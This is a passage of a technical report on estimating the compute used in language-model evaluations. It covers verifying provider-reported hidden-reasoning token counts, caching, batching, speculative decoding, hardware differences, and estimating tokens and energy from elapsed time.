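The 1,469% inflation was the highest average among eight versions of the attack on CoIn, and it would raise a correct $100 bill for reasoning to about $1,569. The lowest average was about 537%. The PALACE figure is how much the auditor's predictions for the manipulated responses rose after the provider had corrupted the training examples. When the provider could only rewrite its answers, the largest average increase was about 30%. The figure for the martingale test is the net excess across 1,000 responses whose reasoning was fully visible.

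Each audit checks a property that usually accompanies an honest count, such as relevance, rather than measuring the number of tokens generated. A false report can have that property too. The provider also supplies much of the evidence and can often run the audit privately before deciding what to submit. A cleverer test of the same evidence therefore makes cheating harder but can't rule it out. In one experiment, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28% when the auditor chose its scoring network only after the provider had committed to a trace.

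The result for visible reasoning is less worrying in practice than it looks, because a customer who has the text can recount the tokens in each response and spot a bill far above the tokenizer's count, even if the running score is normal. Customers cannot do this for hidden reasoning because they don't have the text.

### Attestation, proofs and re-execution

Better evidence would have to come from something the provider doesn't control. Hoque and colleagues suggest trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs and re-execution by a third party.

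Trusted hardware adds the least overhead. It provides a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs approved code and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which code it ran. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* puts the loss of throughput at under 3%. If the hardware only counts tokens, it can verify how the model split a visible text into tokens, but not whether the hidden reasoning submitted to it came from the model. To verify that, the attestation has to cover the inference itself. Customers would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

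*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a prototype that links each charge to a particular call, model and price list. Its receipts record five token counts: input processed in prefill, input read from the cache, tokens written to the cache, reasoning and output. An evaluator estimating compute would want this breakdown. With signed receipts alone, five models ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of their normal throughput, and the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. A signature shows that the provider issued a count, but TokenProv needs attested hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that the count is true. The provider can wait to generate the proof until someone requests an audit. In a test with eight calls, this cut the delay during service from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

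A cryptographic proof of inference lets anyone check that a particular model produced a particular output, without rerunning the model. Some versions, called zero-knowledge proofs, can also keep the weights secret. Generating a proof takes much more computation than running the model, though published estimates disagree about how much. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token response with zkLLM, an earlier system, would take about 18 days. That estimate takes the time to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, 803 seconds, and multiplies it by 2,000. But the per-token figure that *Sable* (2026) gives for zkLLM implies that the 803 seconds already cover about 2,048 tokens. If so, proving a finished response of that length in a single pass would take about 13 minutes.

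Newer systems are faster. *Sable* proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it runs on a better chip. It doesn't yet hide the weights, and a closed provider would insist on hiding them. Across published systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, a response with 10,000 reasoning tokens would take between three minutes and two and a half hours to prove, and responses from the largest closed models could take longer.

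Methods that use less compute provide weaker guarantees or check fewer requests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces part of the cryptography with assumptions about how models behave. Its protocol takes a few milliseconds to commit to a computation, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one on a model with 7 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs a compute-intensive check on fewer than one request in 100,000, which keeps the loss of throughput below 1%. Such rare checks could expose a provider that routinely overcharges, but they would provide little evidence about a particular evaluation, since a run of 500 requests would have at most a 0.5% chance of including an audited one.

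In re-execution, a third party runs the same model on the same input. Anyone with enough hardware can do this for an open model, including one rented through a gateway. If the auditor also has the generated tokens, it can check them all in one parallel pass, much like prefill, instead of generating them again. For a closed model, the auditor would need both the weights and the hidden reasoning. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a precedent for privileged access, but the article they cite covers the source code of high-risk systems and applies only after other checks have proved insufficient. Sending the same prompt again isn't a substitute for re-execution, since the model may reason for a different length each time.

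### What an evaluator may assume

The experiments on proofs and receipts used open models, and most of the methods need the provider to change how it serves requests. For now, an evaluator of a closed model mostly has to trust the provider's count. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that the risk to contracts and reputation may not stop even a large developer from falsifying counts, since companies in other industries have taken such risks when the incentive was strong. They add that smaller providers have less reputation to lose, which is a reason to buy directly from the model's developer where possible.

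The counts are still reasonable to use, as long as the report labels them as provider-reported. The effect of a false count also depends on the comparison. If a provider inflated every count by 20%, the ratio between two runs of the same model would stay the same, but a comparison with another provider's model would be off by 20%. Providers have an incentive to overcount, but a reported count still isn't a safe upper limit on the tokens generated, because it may leave out parallel attempts that the customer never received.

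Evaluators can check parts of the record themselves by recounting the visible text, comparing the charges with the account balance, and looking for responses that arrived too quickly for the number of tokens billed. Timing is partly independent evidence because the customer measures it, although the provider can influence the delay. A good report entry would read "1.2 million output tokens, including reasoning, as reported by the provider", followed by the model version, the date and the evaluator's checks.

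## Why equal token counts can mean unequal compute

Even an exact token count doesn't determine how much compute a run used. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured GPU energy use while 86 open models answered seven benchmarks. Ranking the models by tokens generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order by energy use. Two Gemma models generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same type of chip, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

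Some of that gap comes from differences between the models, but compute per token also varies for a single model, depending on how the provider runs it. The table shows the usual effects on compute for a fixed number of tokens.

| Change | FLOP | Accelerator-seconds | Energy | Visible to API customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | Much lower for repeated input | Lower, mainly in prefill | Lower, mainly in prefill | Usually, as cached tokens |
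| Larger batches | Same | Lower per token | Lower per token | No |
| Speculative decoding | Higher | Usually lower | Lower or higher | No |
| Lower precision | Same number of operations | Lower in large batches | Lower in large batches | Usually not |
| Routing to a smaller model | Lower | Usually lower | Usually lower | Not reliably |
| Newer chips | Same | Usually lower | Usually lower | No |

### A 50-turn run with and without a cache

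An agent usually resends its whole history at every turn. With a prompt cache, the provider stores the keys and values for text the model has already processed, so the model can skip prefill for that text. The new prompt has to match the cached text from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If something changes near the start, the model has to process everything after it again.

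Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context and takes 50 turns. On each turn, the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500, so the context grows by 2,000. The input is 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 12,000 on the second and 108,000 on the last. Over all 50 turns, the input totals 2,950,000 tokens and the output totals 25,000.

Without a cache, the model processes all 2,975,000 tokens. With a perfect cache, it processes each piece of text only once: the first 10,000 tokens, the 25,000 it writes, and 49 tool results of 1,500 tokens each, because the run ends before the model reads the last result. That makes 108,500 tokens, so the uncached run processes about 27 times as many.

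The difference in FLOP is slightly smaller because each new token still attends to all the cached text. The next table uses the model from the earlier example, which has 100 billion active parameters and the attention dimensions of LLaMA 65B.

| | No cache | Perfect cache |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens sent | 2,950,000 | 2,950,000 |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Tokens newly processed | 2,975,000 | 108,500 |
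| FLOP from the 2N term | 5.95 × 10¹⁷ | 0.22 × 10¹⁷ |
| FLOP from attention | 2.87 × 10¹⁷ | 0.15 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total FLOP | 8.82 × 10¹⁷ | 0.37 × 10¹⁷ |

The uncached run therefore needs about 24 times as many FLOP as the cached run. Attention makes up 42% of the cached run's total, so multiplying 2N by the number of newly processed tokens would greatly underestimate its compute.

Real caches are imperfect. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested prompt caching at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Don't Break the Cache*. They describe minimum prompt lengths for caching of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and expiry times from 5 minutes to 24 hours. A timestamp at the start of the system prompt or a change in the list of tools can prevent reuse altogether. If a slow tool lets the cache expire before turn 50, the model has to process all 108,000 input tokens again, and this single miss nearly doubles the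 tokens processed in the whole run.

Caching reduces chip time and energy by a smaller factor than it reduces FLOP, because the model still generates its output one token at a time. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* reports the energy used by a 1-billion-parameter model serving a batch of 16 requests, each with about 4,000 tokens of context. The batch took 1.19 kilojoules when each request produced 10 tokens and 5.93 kilojoules when each produced 512. If energy rises linearly between those points, an output token took about 0.59 joules and an input token about 0.017. At those rates, the 50-turn run would take about 64 kilojoules without a cache and 16 with one, so caching would reduce energy by a factor of four, compared with 24 for FLOP. The rates would be different for a large model with long contexts, but generating output would still limit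 the saving.

The saving in chip time also depends on the workload. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B with and without a cache for shared beginnings of prompts. When 40 queries shared about 3,000 tokens, caching cut the average time per query by a factor of 5.4 to 8.3. Caching made no difference when identical prompts were already in the same batch, because the serving software had already shared most of the prefill work.

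Customers can sometimes detect caching by timing responses. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, sent prompts made of 5,000 random letters. They produced cache hits by sending a prompt up to 25 times and then another with the same beginning, and misses by sending a new random prompt. They collected 250 response times of each kind and tested whether the hits were faster. In September and October 2024, they found caching at 8 of 17 providers. At 7 of those, unrelated customers shared a cache, so one customer's prompt could reduce the work needed for another's. At least five providers have since made changes, such as turning off sharing between organisations.

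Timing tests can miss caching. Gu and colleagues detected none at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had announced that it cached prompts. If the provider reports cached tokens, that count is more informative than timing for a single request.

### Sharing a chip with other customers

A chip that serves 40 requests together can read the model's weights from memory once per decode step and use them for all 40. FLOP per token stays the same, but each request's share of chip time falls.

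Suppose one decode step takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights, plus 0.2 milliseconds for each request's own arithmetic and KV cache. A request running alone takes 20.2 milliseconds per token. With 40 requests, the step takes 28 milliseconds, or 0.7 milliseconds per request. Generating 10,000 tokens uses 202 accelerator-seconds if the request runs alone and 7 if it shares the batch, although the request's arithmetic is the same. The customer would see 10,000 output tokens in both cases, and the size of the batch would depend on how many other customers were using the service.

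The figure also depends on whether the evaluator counts the time a request adds or an equal share of the total time, and either method is reasonable. The fortieth request adds only 0.2 milliseconds to each step, so its 10,000 tokens add 2 accelerator-seconds, while its equal share is 7 accelerator-seconds.

Verma's measurements of Qwen3-8B on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, show how large the effect can be.

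| Requests served together | Output tokens per second | Accelerator-seconds per 1,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139.6 | 7.16 |
| 8 | 947 | 1.06 |
| 32 | 3,377 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 10,230 | 0.10 |
| Continuous batching | 17,686 | 0.06 |

With continuous batching, the server replaces each request in the batch as soon as it finishes. Chip time per token varies 127-fold across the table. In a separate test of the same model, energy per output token fell from 4.70 joules with one request to 0.10 joules with 64.

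A busy API is unlikely to serve one request at a time, so the uncertainty is usually smaller than this. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5 in settings meant to resemble commercial services. Some customers pay more for a faster service tier, which may run smaller batches. Smaller batches produce fewer tokens per hour from the same chips, so each token takes more chip time (*The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, 2026).

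Long contexts weaken the benefit of batching. Requests can share the weights, but each normally needs its own KV cache. If each request in the earlier example needed 2 milliseconds of separate work, 40 requests would take 100 milliseconds per step, or 2.5 milliseconds per request. Batching would then cut the time per request by a factor of about 9 instead of 29. Long contexts also take up memory that could hold other requests. In Verma's test of Qwen3-14B, an H100 had room for the keys and values of 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens each but only 7 of 32,768.

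Tokens from long runs can take more energy than tokens from short ones. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with hard science questions on Qwen 3 32B, using an NVIDIA B200. Answers averaged 627 tokens in conversation and 7,035 on the science questions, where the model reasoned first. At a batch size of 128, reasoning used 1.5 times as much energy per token as conversation. The ratio rose to 2.1 when each workload ran at the largest batch size it allowed, 512 for conversation and 128 for reasoning.

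Batching also helps mixture-of-experts models less than dense ones, because different requests need different experts. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) compared several open models on an H100, and two of them show how batch size can reverse a ranking. Qwen3-14B uses all of its roughly 14 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion.

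| | Energy per token, 1 request | Energy per token, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5.64 J | 0.136 J |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 1.60 J | 0.192 J |

Under the 2N rule, the mixture-of-experts model uses about a fifth of the other model's FLOP per token in both columns. It uses much less energy per token when serving one request, but 41% more when serving 64 at once. An evaluator who knew the exact number of active parameters would still need to know the batch size to tell which model used more energy per token.

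Batching can change what a model writes. Chips round numbers during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and batch size can change that order. If two next tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Verma ran one prompt alone and in several batches at that setting. In a batch of eight, the output diverged from the prompt-alone output at the 58th token, while the larger batches matched it. The difference did not reappear when Verma repeated the test, so the result shows only that batching can change the output. Turning on the prompt cache had a more consistent effect, changing the text for about half the prompts on Qwen3-8B.

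In an agent run, one different token can lead to a different tool call and a different number of turns. Identical requests can produce different outputs anyway, so an evaluator shouldn't treat such a difference as a sign of a particular batch size.

### Changes in how the provider runs the model

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by doing more arithmetic. A small, fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the proposed tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. Under standard assumptions, this doesn't change the probability of each possible output, so customers can't detect it from the text.

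Suppose the model checks 16 tokens in a pass and the text advances by four. It does 16 tokens' worth of arithmetic for four tokens of output, or about 8N FLOP per output token instead of 2N, plus the drafter's work. The output count normally includes only those four tokens.

The ratio depends on how predictable the text is. Ma and colleagues tested one drafter that had Qwen3-Coder check 16 tokens at a time. The model accepted 5.9 tokens per check on code and 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation, so it did about two to three times the usual arithmetic per output token on code and about four to eight times on conversation. The exact ratios depend on whether the acceptance figures include the token the model itself adds at each check.

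This extra arithmetic can still save chip time and energy, because the chip reads the model's weights once for several tokens. In Ma and colleagues' study of 11 models, speculative decoding shortened the time between tokens by a factor of 1.3 to 4.3 with one request at a time, and the best drafter for each model saved a median of 54% of decode energy. With 64 requests at a time, the best drafters still saved 15% to 52% on the models that could handle that many, but some other drafters increased energy use. At that batch size, the Qwen3-Coder drafter saved 51% on code but increased energy use on conversation.

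Some versions use even more arithmetic to reduce the delay. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a drafter that prepares for several possible results of a check before the check finishes. If the drafter drafts four tokens at a time and prepares three guesses for each place where the check could end, it processes 15 times as many draft tokens as the ordinary method.

A provider can also store and process numbers at lower precision, for example with 8 bits each instead of 16. The number of arithmetic operations stays about the same, but the chip moves less data and can often do more operations per second. Yang and Armour found that FP8, a common 8-bit format, reduced GPU energy by about a quarter on servers kept full of requests, with no measurable change in average benchmark scores. In smaller batches, converting numbers between formats can use more energy than the lower precision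 saves. Chung and colleagues found that FP8 used more energy in all seven of their comparisons with batches of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. With batches of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%.

A model's numerical precision is hard to detect from its text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four open models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The models also answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or precision correctly. A larger reduction in precision may be easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected 4-bit versions of a model with 4 billion parameters using every type of prompt tested, but detection on smaller models depended on the prompt. The test requires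 a trusted copy of the original model for comparison, which outside evaluators of closed models don't have.

Routing a request to another model can change its FLOP directly, because that model may have a different number of active parameters. Suppose a service sends 30% of its requests to a model with a tenth of the active parameters. If the requests have similar token counts, total FLOP falls by about 27%, but an estimate that assumes the original model would be ten times too high for each rerouted request. Such routing isn't necessarily dishonest; Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sends requests to a less busy version of the model when demand is high.

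*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives a formula for the number of test queries needed to detect occasional routing:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that an answer from the substitute is recognisable, and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to detect the substitution. If the service reroutes 10% of requests and half of the substitute's answers are recognisable, about 60 queries reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. If only one in a hundred of those answers is recognisable, it takes about 3,000.

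### The same work on different chips

A faster chip running the same model does the same number of FLOP in fewer accelerator-seconds, so a figure in accelerator-seconds is clear only if the type of chip is stated. Chips also differ in how much energy they use. When Yang and Armour moved the same models between machines, energy use changed to between 0.5 and 2.2 times its original level, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. Evaluators can therefore compare the energy use of two open models fairly well on any one machine, but closed models from different providers may run on different hardware.

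Newer chips usually use less energy. Chung and colleagues compared NVIDIA's B200 with the older H100 under the same limits on the time between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35%. Individual results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The exceptions were mostly under strict time limits, where spreading the work over more H100s was sometimes more efficient.

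Using more chips provides more memory for batches, which can reduce the energy used per token. In Chung and colleagues' tests of the open model GPT OSS 120B, one H100 could serve at most 64 requests together. Two H100s could serve 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below the single chip's. A single B200 has more memory than an H100 and could fit the model with large batches, so adding a second B200 only increased energy use.

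No fixed conversion factor between chips works for every model. *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026), a report by the consultancy Signal65, compared the two chips on three models. The AMD chip's median throughput was 1.30 and 1.27 times the NVIDIA chip's on two of the models, but 0.86 times on the third, Kimi-K2.6. On Kimi-K2.6 alone, the ratio ranged from 0.76 to 1.96 depending on the workload. On one of the other two models, the chips ran different serving software, so that ratio reflects software as well as hardware.

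### One open model on fifteen hosts

Open models show how much the provider matters, because many companies can serve the same weights. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 hosts of one OpenAI model. A selection of these hosts shows the spread in late 2026.

| Host | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Accuracy relative to a reference service | Failed requests |
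|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 | 92% | 0.7% |
| Groq | 3.7 | $0.32 | 90% | 4.7% |
| Google Vertex | 6.3 | $0.21 | 78% | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 11.0 | $0.07 | 100% | 11.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 11.2 | $0.35 | 104% | 3.4% |
| Together AI | 16.6 | $0.35 | 81% | 7.3% |
| DeepInfra | 86.0 | $0.09 | 98% | 31.6% |

The slowest host takes about 96 times as long per task as the fastest. DeepInfra's high failure rate suggests that overload may explain its result, but the range is 18-fold even without DeepInfra. The number of active parameters is the same on every host, so the 2N rule gives the same FLOP per token for all of them, but their chip time and energy could still be very different. For example, Cerebras and Groq use chips of their own design, so their accelerator-seconds aren't comparable with a GPU's.

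The accuracy column suggests that some hosts also run the model differently. Lower precision could explain the differences in accuracy, as could mistakes in formatting prompts or handling tool calls. The benchmark doesn't identify the cause, and small differences may be due to chance.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, also reports on its developer site that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across vendors, and it offers a public benchmark for comparing them. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a later tool for checking whether a host runs an open model accurately. These tools check the quality of the output, so a host could pass with any chip or batch size.

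Price is a limited guide to these differences. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to hosted open models through the service AI Ping in late 2025. Listed prices tended to stay close to the developer's own price, while speed and context length varied more. In one comparison, choosing among hosts of DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about 90% higher average throughput than using DeepSeek's own service.

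### What providers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report cached tokens in their API responses. An evaluator can therefore count newly processed tokens by adding input and output tokens, leaving out those read from the cache. Tokens written to the cache still count because the model had to process them first. This count may not account for work that the serving software shared without reporting it.

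The usage record omits the batch size, the type of chip, the numerical precision and the number of rejected draft tokens. It may name the model, but requests listed under the same name could have gone to different versions.

Customers have more control over caching than over the other mechanisms. Lumer and colleagues prevented cache hits by putting a new random identifier at the start of each prompt, and allowed them by keeping the beginning unchanged. An evaluator can run a task both ways to see how much of the input the cache covers. An ordinary API request doesn't let the evaluator hold the batch size or the chip constant.

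## Elapsed time as a proxy

An evaluator can time a run without relying on the provider's token counts. Chips need time to do arithmetic, so a longer run often involves more computation. But elapsed time also includes delays that involve no model computation for the customer, such as sending the request over the network, waiting for a free chip or waiting for a web page to load.

For a single request, the elapsed time is roughly:

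elapsed time = network + queue + prefill + (hidden tokens + visible tokens) × time per token

*Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) bases its definition of latency on waiting time, input size and output size. The elapsed time of an agent run includes this latency for every turn, plus the time taken by tools and failed requests.

| Part of the elapsed time | Is the model computing for the customer? | What the customer can time |
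|---|---|---|
| Network | No | Roughly, by pinging the server |
| Queue | No | Only together with prefill |
| Prefill | Yes | Only together with the queue |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes | On some APIs, from events in the stream |
| Visible decode | Yes | From the first piece of text to the last |
| Tools | Usually not | From the customer's own log, or from events for hosted tools |
| Failed requests and waits before retrying | Mostly not | Yes, if the client logs every attempt |

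Engineers often report the time to first token, which on the server consists of queueing and prefill, according to *FairBatching* (2025). For a model that hides its reasoning, the wait for the first visible text also includes all the reasoning before it. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore has a separate measure, the time to first answer token.

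### What a streaming client can timestamp

When streaming is on, the server sends the response in pieces and the client can record when each one arrives. Otherwise, the client has only a start time and an end time for each request.

OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* lists events that mark when a response is created, when each new piece of text arrives and when the response is complete. The time from sending the request to receiving the first text combines network delay, queueing, prefill and hidden reasoning. The time from the first piece of text to the last covers visible decode. Searches and code that run on OpenAI's side have their own start and completion events, so a client can time them too.

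Anthropic's stream also sends an event when a block of reasoning opens and another when it closes, even if the block arrives empty. The time between the two events may be a fair measure of reasoning time, but Anthropic documents their order rather than their exact timing. An evaluator can check by plotting the gap against the reasoning tokens in the usage record for a few dozen requests. If the two don't rise together, the gap is a poor measure. It also leaves out some work that happens outside the blocks, as Anthropic tells customers to expect a pause of several seconds before a progress update opens.

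Turning off reasoning summaries makes the answer start sooner because the server skips streaming the reasoning, but the model reasons just as much. Evaluators should therefore keep this setting the same across runs.

Text can also arrive unevenly. Anthropic's older documentation page *Extended thinking* says that the streaming system processes content in batches, so large chunks may alternate with single tokens. A rate measured over a few chunks could therefore be far from the generation rate. It's safer to use a long answer and divide the number of tokens that arrived after the first chunk by the time between the first and last chunks.

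A client can estimate network time by pinging the server. OpenAI also returns a header, `openai-processing-ms`, which its *API Overview* describes as the time taken to process the request. Subtracting this value from the total time of an unstreamed request gives another estimate of network time. In a streamed response, the headers arrive before the text, so this figure can't cover the whole generation.

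Published speeds need the same care, because "tokens per second" has at least two definitions. Li and colleagues divide output tokens by the generation time after the first token. Since November 2026, Artificial Analysis has divided them by the full duration of the request, including the initial wait. If a reply starts after 4 seconds and delivers 200 tokens over the next 2 seconds, its speed is about 100 tokens per second by the first definition and 33 by the second.

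### Subtracting tools and retries

Tool use can take up much of an agent's run time. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (Bian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) timed an agent that answered questions by browsing websites. Fetching and parsing a page took a median of about 6 seconds, and interacting with the web took up to 53.7% of the total run time.

The model's active time is the total time during which at least one model call was open. Subtracting tool time from the length of the run underestimates it when tools and model calls overlap. For example, if a run lasts 10 minutes and its tools run for 4, but model calls for another part of the task are open during 3 of those 4 minutes, subtraction gives 6 minutes instead of 9. If several calls ran at once, the evaluator should also record the sum of their durations, since each call used its own compute.

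Retries are easier to miss because the client software often makes them automatically. The OpenAI and Anthropic packages each retry twice by default, according to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*. Inspect adds its own retries, waiting 3 seconds after the first failure and longer after each one, reaching about 25 minutes after the tenth. If each wait is double the last, ten failures in a row add about 51 minutes during which the model may have done nothing.

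Inspect also records "working time", which leaves out failed requests, waits before retries and waits for shared resources. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes two problems with using it to estimate model time. Working time includes tool calls, and for some providers it also includes retries made inside the client package, because Inspect can't separate them from the successful request. An evaluator can avoid the second problem by turning off the package's retries and logging each attempt as a separate request.

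### Estimating hidden tokens from a delay

Timing can give a rough count of hidden tokens when there is no usage record, as with a log that contains only text and timestamps. Suppose a reply takes 130 seconds and streams 500 visible tokens at 80 per second. The visible text takes 6.25 seconds, so 123.75 seconds pass before it begins. If the network delay is negligible, queueing and prefill take 2 seconds, and the model generates hidden tokens at the same speed as visible ones, then it generated about 9,700 hidden tokens (121.75 × 80).

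The evaluator doesn't know the reasoning speed or the other delays, so the result should be a range.

| Estimate | Tokens per second | Other delay | Hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 20 seconds | 5,200 |
| Central | 80 | 2 seconds | 9,700 |
| High | 120 | 0 seconds | 14,900 |

The high estimate is nearly three times the low one, mostly because the speed is uncertain. With the speed fixed at 80, changing the delay from 0 to 20 seconds only lowers the estimate from 9,900 to 8,300. With the delay fixed at 2 seconds, changing the speed from 50 to 120 raises it from 6,100 to 14,600. The model could generate reasoning faster or slower than the answer, for example because speculative decoding works better on predictable text.

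An evaluator can narrow the range by sending calibration requests with known token counts to the same model at about the same time as the runs of interest. Fitting a line to the calibration requests' elapsed times and output token counts gives the time per token, and the line's intercept estimates the fixed delay. The calibration prompts should be about as long as those in the runs of interest, because longer prompts take longer to process.

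The same arithmetic can check a reported count. If the usage record for the 130-second reply listed 25,000 reasoning tokens, the model would have had to generate more than 200 per second, 2.5 times the visible rate. The provider might have run several attempts in parallel, slowed the delivery of the text or reported a wrong count. A count that seems too low for the delay is weaker evidence of an error, because a long queue could also explain the delay. At 80 tokens per second, 3,000 reasoning tokens would take 37.5 seconds, leaving more than 80 seconds to account for.

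Artificial Analysis previously did this calculation in reverse, using a model's average number of reasoning tokens and its output speed to estimate the wait for an answer. It now measures the wait on each request.

### From time to energy

Energy is power multiplied by time. A customer can measure the time but not the power, so two studies by overlapping teams took the power figure from machines whose power they could measure.

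Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, used two small Mistral models that were available both as open weights and through Mistral's API. They ran 100 synthetic prompts ten times on each of six types of NVIDIA GPU, and ten times each through the free and paid APIs. They spread the API runs over the day to include busy periods. Their formula was:

estimated API energy = average local power × average API time

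The results for Mistral-7B show why total time is misleading unless the runs produce similar amounts of text.

| Where it ran | Tokens | Seconds | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 286,219 | 2,447 | 8.5 |
| H100, PCIe version | 327,674 | 1,820 | 5.6 |
| H200 | 327,674 | 1,559 | 4.8 |
| Free API | 111,272 | 718 | 6.5 |

The API finished in less than half the H200's time but produced only about a third as many tokens and was slower per token. Krupp and colleagues judged the PCIe H100 a good stand-in for the API's hardware. On that basis, they estimated that the 100 prompts used 100.6 watt-hours on Mistral-7B's free API and 203.3 watt-hours for the larger Mistral-NeMo.

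These published figures come from multiplying the local energy per token by the API's token count. API time affected them only through the choice of GPU. Applying the formula directly to Mistral-7B gives about 117 watt-hours with that H100 and between 77 and 157 across the six GPUs, so the choice of hardware alone can double the estimate.

Krupp and colleagues conclude that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy. Their conclusion depends on the provider using comparable hardware, GPUs near full load drawing roughly constant power, and GPU computation dominating API time. The local runs used one GPU and batches of eight. If the API requests ran one at a time, the study would be comparing the speed at which a machine processes a batch with the speed at which one customer receives text. Krupp and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could split a model over several GPUs, which would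 reduce the time but increase the power. They had no measurement of the API's energy use, so the error of the estimates is unknown.

Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, made a more detailed comparison with Mistral-Small-2603, a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active parameters. They varied the input from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and the output from 500 to 2,000, and repeated each of the 80 combinations 80 times. A random number at the start of each prompt prevented caching. Locally, they tested three hardware setups with five batch sizes each, and for each of these 15 configurations they fitted one model of time and one of energy. Both had the same form, where I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens:

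time or energy = a + bI + cI² + dO + eIO

For the API, they could fit only the time model. They pinged the server every second to estimate the network delay, subtracted it and removed outliers. The result, in milliseconds, was:

API time = 92 + 0.0181 I + (2.70 × 10⁻⁷) I² + 6.71 O + (1.23 × 10⁻⁵) IO

Reading 200,000 uncached tokens takes about 14 seconds in this model, compared with 0.2 seconds for 10,000. The 2-second allowance for queue and prefill in the 130-second example would therefore be too short for a very long prompt.

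The team then found the local configuration whose fitted times were closest to the API's and used that configuration's energy model for the API. The closest was two H200s serving one request at a time, with a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 1.87 seconds. The next closest differed by 3.37 seconds, and the furthest by 10.42 seconds. The fitted formulas give the following predictions for three requests.

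| Input tokens | Output tokens | API time | Local time | Local energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 14.0 s | 9.0 s | 1.4 Wh |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 12.5 s | 11.2 s | 2.8 Wh |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 32.9 s | 34.5 s | 9.3 Wh |

The match is poor for short inputs, where the API takes about 55% longer than the local machine. The table is also evidence against the first study's assumption of constant power. Between the first and last rows, the local machine's running time rises by a factor of 3.8 and its energy use by a factor of 6.5, so its average power rises from about 570 to 970 watts.

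The fitted models explain about 99% of the variation in time in the filtered data, but this doesn't show that the energy estimate for the API is accurate. A commercial service would normally batch requests, so a configuration that devotes two H200s to one customer could greatly overstate the energy per request. *The Real Cost of Context* presents its result as an estimate that assumes the chosen configuration's power use. The estimate covers only GPU energy, and the paper says that models with other kinds of attention may need different formulas.

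### When time and compute diverge

Parallel work adds compute without adding much time. In the earlier example, eight parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each would finish in about 125 seconds at 80 tokens per second, the same time as a single attempt. An estimate based on the delay would therefore miss seven of them.

Extra work can even make a run faster. Bian and colleagues designed a system in which a smaller model predicts the agent's next actions and fetches the web pages in advance, while the main model is still reasoning. The system cut the time the agent spent on the web by a factor of up to 3.2, but it required additional model calls and page requests, some of which proved useless.

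Faster service tiers make an estimate too low, because they reduce time without a matching reduction in work. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the output speed, with little improvement in time to first token. An evaluator who applied the standard speed to a request that ran 2.5 times as fast would miss 60% of the tokens. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a similar service, called Priority processing until July 2026. When Bian and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o in September 2025, the average response time fell from 9.39 seconds to 5.08.

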